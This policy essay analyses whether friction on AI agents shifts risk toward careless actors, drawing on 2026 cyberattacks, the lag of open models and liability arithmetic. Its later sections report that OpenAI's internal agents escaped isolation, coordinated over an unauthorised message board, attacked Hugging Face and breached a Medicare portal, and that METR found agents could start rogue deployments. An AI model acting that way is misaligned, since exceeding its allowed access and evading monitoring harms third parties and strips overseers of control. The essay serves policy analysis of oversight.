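Recent attacks suggest that criminals can already do a lot without the best models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. These attacks are easy to recognise, so part of the reported rise could come from defenders learning what to look for.

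One such program, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its user describes a goal in ordinary language, and its agents then scan the target, break in and copy data with little further help. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several organisations at once (JC Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

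ARTEX can run on many models, including Claude and GPT, but attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says these models are capable and inexpensive, and show no visible safeguards when the user presents the job as a security test. This is some evidence that safeguards on the leading American models drive attackers to other models, though price alone might explain the choice.

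The attackers lost little by using weaker models, so withholding Mythos Preview from the public could not have stopped their attacks. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Withdrawing the hacking software did not stop them either. ARTEX's developer, who said it was for authorised tests, removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. On 5 December the FBI described ARTEX as an example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The same week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner,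 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

Friction therefore affects dangerous uses mainly when the danger comes from an ability that only closed models have. Finding thousands of unknown flaws in well-defended software was probably such an ability in April 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies have since discovered far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation in early November. This is consistent with criminals still relying on old weaknesses.

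### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The American standards agency NIST also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

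The latest measurement, from October, gives a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In May, Epoch had found a four-month gap in general ability.

Some results make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data developers cannot see.

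An open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed models. NIST (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Few firms would use an agent that fails nine times out of ten, but an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The odds against a real company would be worse, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

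Withholding a model keeps its abilities from criminals only until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes six months, keeping the closed model private for two years protects against misuse by criminals for only six months. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

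Developers of open models can also delay dangerous uses, but so far they have done so only briefly. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August so that selected security partners could test it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

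The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the delay before widely available models match the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people can prepare for what they know criminals will soon be able to do. Training the first model with a given ability may be very expensive, but matching it becomes much cheaper within a few years. A government might therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but it could not keep a given ability restricted for long without increasingly invasive controls.

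To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases and that researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparations start sooner. The preparations need not involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan how to recover from a large attack, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and applies the idea only to misuse, not to AI systems that escape human control.

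*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. Restricting diffusion blocks useful applications along with harmful ones, a problem adaptation avoids.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic controls designed for superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They cite the response to the Flash Crash as an example. Regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, rather than banning automated trading.

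A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas copying model weights requires no scarce material.

The case for resilience supports a long-term policy more persuasively than it supports releasing everything now. Resilience takes time to build, and a short restriction can provide some of that time.

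### What defenders did with the time

Restricted access to Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether people use a buffer. On 22 May, about six weeks after announcing the model, Anthropic reported that some 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

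Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. They had fixed only 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

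The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, because many reports were only weeks old and the industry customarily allows 90 days for a fix. Anthropic also had a reason to keep unfixed flaws secret. But outsiders could not check how dangerous those flaws were, so Schneier's complaint about the missing details is reasonable.

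The figures also don't measure how much the restriction itself helped. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders could have used Mythos just as well if Anthropic had released it to everyone. The restriction helped by giving them some time to use it while most attackers did not have it.

A fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. After a year, 8 per cent were still unfixed. The table compares that pace with AISI's estimate of the lag. It assumes that someone reports the flaw on the first day, and that half of the systems still without the fix install it every 55 days.

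| Time to write the fix | Still exposed if open models catch up in 4 months | Still exposed if they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 26% | 8% |
| 90 days | 69% | 22% |

The real shares are probably higher, because defenders don't find every flaw on the first day and because this constant pace would leave only 1 per cent of systems exposed after a year, rather than 8. Even so, a buffer of several months is long enough to protect most users of software whose makers fix flaws quickly, though it does much less for a hospital that updates its systems once a year.

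A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. That precaution protects them less if an agent can work out the flaw from the fix.

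### When a delay ends all at once

Delaying deployment could also lead to more harm later. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that gradual releases give people and institutions time to understand AI systems and adapt. OpenAI makes money by releasing models, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Society often learns from small failures, as regulators did from the Flash Crash.

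Suppose 1,000 firms want to use an agent with a hidden fault that will cost each user $1 million and take a year to come to light. If 100 firms adopt the agent in the first year, they lose $100 million and the other 900 learn from their experience. If a legal barrier instead holds back all 1,000 firms for five years and nobody finds the fault in that time, they might all adopt the agent in the same year once the barrier is lifted, and lose $1 billion.

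This problem depends on the kind of friction. A firm that uses an agent under supervision still finds out how it fails, because the clerk who corrects its mistakes can record them, but a firm that holds off using the agent until it has a court ruling or an insurance policy learns nothing from it in the meantime.

Learning from failure works for wrong refunds, which are small and frequent, but not for attacks on power grids, where even a few would be unacceptable. For AI abilities that could enable such attacks, giving selected defenders access first seems better than either a general release or complete secrecy, since they can find many of the problems before an attacker does.

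The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for can also close without anyone removing a barrier. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. ARTEX, a free program, had a similar effect without any new model. Criminals already had access to cheap models that could hack, and within about a month of ARTEX's release they were using it to attack organisations around the world. Attackers' slowness to adopt agents therefore gives defenders little protection, because the release of a single program like ARTEX can end that delay.

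### What delay costs

People lose the benefits of an agent while they wait for it. If driverless taxis cause as few serious injuries as Waymo's figures suggest, keeping them out of a city for a year would lead to avoidable injuries. A similar delay to software that screens for diabetic eye disease would leave some patients unexamined. These losses are harder to see than an accident because nobody can identify the people who would have avoided harm.

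In cybersecurity, delay can also take tools from the people it is meant to protect. When a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse it. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The executives were not neutral, since many of them worked for companies that wanted the models. The loss was also uneven, because some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview, as Techzine reported, while the European Union lost its promised access.

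Open models can fill part of the gap. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both points can be true, since Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff to start using a new model immediately.

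Most defenders are more like the hospital. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if his agent crashes a server, but a hospital could lose access to patients' records if its agent did the same. The hospital therefore needs its agent to be much more reliable, and the friction that sensibly keeps the agent under supervision also slows the hospital's defence.

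The FBI wants companies to relax that supervision for some steps. It recommends that software revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. It still wants a person to approve payments. The difference makes sense because a company can reconnect a computer it isolated by mistake but may never recover money it sent to a thief. Waiting for approval is also risky when an attack takes less than three hours, since a security team that works 40 hours a week is away 76 per cent of the time.

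## The argument that friction leaves risk with fewer, less careful actors

One argument is that costs, lawsuits and rules discourage organisations that worry about doing harm, such as a cautious hospital, and leave capable agents to those that don't, such as a gang with little to lose.

According to this argument, friction reduces the number of actors (people, companies or governments) that deploy agents, and those that still deploy them are less careful, on average, than those that gave up. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a demanding safety test would reduce the number of actors but mostly keep out careless ones. Even if both claims are true, total harm may fall.

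### Which firms a barrier removes

An actor has a financial reason to deploy an agent if

b > c + s × h,

where b is the benefit to the actor, c is the cost of complying with rules and contracts, h is the average harm the agent does to others, and s is the share of that harm the actor will have to pay for.

Suppose three firms could each earn $100,000 a year from an agent. One firm is careful, and its agent does an average of $10,000 of harm a year. The other two are careless, and their agents do an average of $150,000 each. One careless firm is rich and obeys the rules. The other has almost no money, ignores the rules and would pay for only 2 per cent of the harm if it lost in court.

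| Conditions | Careful firm | Careless rich firm | Careless poor firm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules cost $20,000, no liability | Gains $80,000 | Gains $80,000 | Gains $100,000 | $310,000 |
| Rules cost $20,000, full liability | Gains $70,000 | Stays out, or would lose $70,000 | Gains $97,000 | $160,000 |
| Rules cost $95,000, full liability | Stays out, or would lose $5,000 | Stays out, or would lose $145,000 | Gains $97,000 | $150,000 |

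Liability drives out the careless rich firm, and the average harm per remaining user falls from about $103,000 to $80,000. More expensive rules then drive out the careful firm, and the average rises to $150,000. Total harm falls both times, but driving out the careful firm prevents only $10,000 of harm and forgoes the $70,000 the firm would have gained after paying for all the harm it did.

The argument is therefore stronger against costly paperwork than against liability. Liability costs more for firms that do more harm, provided they can pay. A fixed compliance cost is the same for careful and careless firms, and a firm that ignores the rules avoids it. The example assumes, though, that the rules make nobody safer. If part of the $95,000 paid for better checks at firms that stayed in business, the rules would look less wasteful.

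### What could make total harm rise

Now suppose 100 careful users cause 1 unit of harm each and 10 careless users cause 5 each, for a total of 150. Friction removes 80 of the careful users and 2 of the careless ones, and the remaining 28 cause 60 units. As the argument claims, there are fewer users and they are less careful on average, so harm per user rises from 1.4 to 2.1. But total harm falls by 60 per cent, which makes people much safer.

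Removing users can't by itself raise the total harm, because every user in the example causes some. The total would pass 150 again only if each of the eight remaining careless users caused more than 16 units.

That could happen if customers moved to them. Suppose each of the original 110 users did one unit of work, and harm is proportional to work. The 82 who left would leave 82 units undone. Careless users would need to take over only 18 of those units, about 22 per cent, to add 90 units of harm and bring the total back to 150.

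Whether customers would move to a less careful provider depends on what they were buying. If a bookkeeping firm gives up its agent, a clerk can still pay the bills, so clients have little reason to switch to a careless competitor unless it is much cheaper. Illinois has banned AI from conducting therapy, but someone there who wants to talk to an AI at midnight can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. Similarly, high prices for new light aircraft kept some pilots in older or homebuilt planes.

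Total harm could also rise if the users who left had been protecting other people. If each of the 80 careful users had been preventing more than about 1.1 units of harm by others, it would exceed 150 after they left. A security company that finds software flaws before criminals do might well prevent that much, but a shop that uses an agent for refunds would not. The argument is therefore strongest against barriers that affect defenders, such as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

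### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors matters when a single one can affect everybody. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, for example, nobody can recall all the copies. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when several actors can each take such a step, and each judges its value independently, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. That actor is likely to have overestimated the benefits, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

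Suppose releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it. With only three such developers, the chance falls to 27 per cent. But if friction leaves three less careful developers, each with a 30 per cent chance of misjudging the release, the chance is 66 per cent, about the same as with the original ten.

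Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors in this position should defer more to the group, for instance by holding back when most of the others would. This could help among developers who talk to each other and share a concern about safety, but a developer that cares little about safety is unlikely to defer to the others.

Friction can keep firms from using good agents without stopping criminals. A firm might need the consent of an insurer, a regulator, a bank, a works council and its own lawyers before it can use an agent, while a criminal would seek none of these approvals. If each of the five has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good agent, the firm will be unable to use 41 per cent of good agents.

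### AI companies and their own agents

AI companies usually put their most capable agents to work on their own projects before customers can use them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes three ways internal deployment can differ from public use. The agents may have weaker safeguards, more access to the company's systems, and more consequential work, such as AI research itself. Companies also internally use "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. In the selection model, an AI company benefits greatly from internal use, its compliance costs are fairly low, and there is a good chance that outsiders will never learn of any harm.

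Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems, was mainly concerned about two hypothetical scenarios. In one, agents that help to build their successors secretly pursue their own goals, and people lose control of them. In the other, a company or a few people inside it use capable agents to gain enormous power, perhaps even to overthrow a government. The second is a problem for the arithmetic above because it gets worse when fewer actors have the technology, even if total accidents fall.

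METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers evidence on the first. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR then assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

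METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months.

Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important enough to include. However, the companies could not veto the public report, so these limits probably reduced the evidence in it but did not determine its conclusion.

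### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Two incidents in the following months involved agents that OpenAI was using internally. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that more than half of them joined the attack.

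According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible for the incident. An internal team had noticed some unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI traced the activity only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

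OpenAI had given these agents fewer safeguards than its public products have. It also had software that monitored its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it during these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

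That comparison suggests that a company can be much less careful with its own agents than with the ones it sells. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards, which was to find out what the model could do without them. But it could have monitored the agents' reasoning without interfering with that purpose, so the reason does not explain why the monitors were off.

The other incident happened earlier, on 19 June, but came to light later. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This agent also lacked a public model's usual safeguards. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

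OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the notice to an email address meant for public tips, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another nine days. The harm seems to have been small, but for 12 weeks the people running the portal didn't know they had a weakness to fix.

The two incidents suggest that barriers to outside use do not limit a developer's internal use. A hospital that refuses to buy an agent, for example, has no influence over how the developer tests it. But neither incident is good evidence that friction moved risk into OpenAI, because the company would have trained and tested its research model even if customers, insurers and regulators had welcomed every agent it offered.

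The available dates also don't show companies keeping models to themselves for longer as friction grows. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release in 2023, and that the period has since become shorter. Their example is GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. Developers may also come to withhold their best agents for a commercial reason, to avoid helping competitors speed up their AI research, whether or not anyone regulates release.

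### What the law requires for internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps, based on a study of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including their provisions for regular risk summaries, as well as the EU's rules and a proposed American federal law.

The first is unclear scope. Both state laws require a large developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could let a few engineers try a new agent, then a whole department, with no obvious point at which the duty begins. The federal proposal would forbid developers from deploying a model without complying, but only if the model leaves their custody.

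The EU's AI Act may reach further, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper think agents used to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption, but its boundaries haven't been tested.

The second gap is that an assessment can quickly go out of date. Suppose a company assesses an agent in January, then trains it on internal code and connects it to new tools in February. By March the agent may be far more capable, though each change looked minor. The next quarterly summary should mention this, but until then the company decides whether any change is big enough to disclose.

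The third gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. When a public product fails, customers complain and researchers investigate, but an internal agent may fail without anyone outside the company noticing. The two states receive summaries instead of the test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. American nuclear plants, by comparison, have government inspectors on site.

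The laws also require developers to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These rules probably would not have brought an earlier warning of the Medicare breach, because California's definition of an incident concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and developers report to the state, not to the victim.

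OpenAI's agents had also been active on an obscure public German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Outsiders would probably have found nothing if the agents had written the same messages on OpenAI's own computers.

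### Staff who use agents without approval

Employees can also deploy agents that their employer has not approved. *Why staff using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work could create problems* (Abigael, 2026) reports expert warnings that such "shadow AI" can expose firms to data breaches. With an agent, there is also a risk that it will act on the information it finds.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article, describes employees connecting OpenClaw and similar personal agents to company systems, often without the IT department's approval. Such an agent can use whatever the employee's computer can reach, including files and email, and its actions may look like the employee's own to the company's systems.

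Neither article gives a count, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The Census study of AI adoption found that some workers used AI that their firms did not report, but most of this use probably involved chatbots. The best-known mishaps do not always involve workplaces either. In August 2026, a private user's OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and removed someone from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026). But an employee could give a similar agent access to a customer database.

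A firm that bans agents may therefore get careless use instead of none. Suppose 100 employees would use an approved agent, and a personal agent does five times as much harm as an approved one because nobody has limited its permissions. A ban reduces harm as long as fewer than 20 of the 100 employees defy it. If more do, the firm would be safer providing an agent with narrow permissions and a record of its actions. The firm might also learn from the employees who ignore the ban, since they have presumably found work that an agent does well.

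### Criminals, governments and firms under weaker rules

Criminals are the most obvious example of careless actors who remain when others leave, but most of them would use agents with or without friction. If half of all lawful users gave up their agents, criminals would make up a larger share of users, but their number would not grow. Average harm per user would rise, but that is no reason to remove a barrier unless it also weakens victims' defences.

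Governments can also avoid many of the barriers. They often can't be sued without their consent, and they can usually cover losses from taxes instead of buying insurance. Lawsuits and insurers therefore give them less reason to be careful, though this doesn't make them careless. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A developer can still impose conditions when a government needs its model. In a March 2026 statement on its agreement with the US defence department, OpenAI (2026) said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, keep security-cleared staff involved, and not supply versions without safety training. These are the company's own assurances, and they don't show how the department uses the models. A government that builds its own model or downloads an open-weight one doesn't have to accept such conditions.

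Companies may also be able to operate where rules are weaker. This is difficult for a company that wants to sell an agent in Europe, because the AI Act also covers foreign suppliers. It is easier for a company that uses its agent only internally. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and California's duties on internal use cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company could therefore use a powerful model internally with fewer obligations, though the cost of training one limits how many such companies can exist. Moving research abroad would also mean moving or replacing staff and computers, which may cost more than complying.

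### Supervising the actors who remain

A small number of actors is also easier to supervise. METR could examine the best internal agents at four companies within about a month, but nobody could do the same at thousands of bookkeeping firms. A regulator could put permanent inspectors in a handful of AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

Supervisors still need access, and a company this important can be hard to pressure. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI could redact private information, and the later break-in to its own systems was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

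Elected officials have had trouble getting information too. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in August to ask about the July incidents and request the agents' logs. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's answer "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs. Attackers might have learned useful techniques from some of them, which would be a good reason to keep those logs from the public but not necessarily from a regulator.

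Another reply is that some friction selects careful users. In the example with 110 users, the average got worse because friction removed 80 per cent of the careful users and only 20 per cent of the careless ones. If a developer instead vetted applicants and admitted 20 careful users and one careless one, total harm would be 25 units and the average about 1.2 per user, lower than before. Restricted release, such as Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos Preview, can work this way if the developer is good at telling careful organisations from careless ones.

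It is hard for a developer to judge how careful an applicant is. The developer can easily check that the applicant is a large, well-known company, but such companies aren't always careful. OpenAI is large, well known and expert in AI safety, but its agents still attacked another company while its monitors were off. A small hospital with strict procedures might handle a powerful model more safely, yet be less likely to be chosen.

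Lawmakers can also extend the rules to internal use. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One was to consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties. The government does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

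Delaney and colleagues propose a way to make existing duties more useful. Each time a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. It would cover misbehaviour by the model and misuse by employees, giving evidence of what each could do, why they might do it and what would stop them. Regulators would receive the details about employees in confidence, because publishing them could help a malicious insider.

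Extending the rules should work better for AI companies than for most of the other actors who avoid friction. There are few such companies, their names are public, and they have a lot of money to lose, so a government can increase both the penalties for carelessness and the chance that a careless company faces them. OpenAI has already tightened its own rules and now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

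However, a reporting duty depends on the company knowing what its agents have done. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. The agent broke into the portal in June, but a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would not have expired until mid-August.
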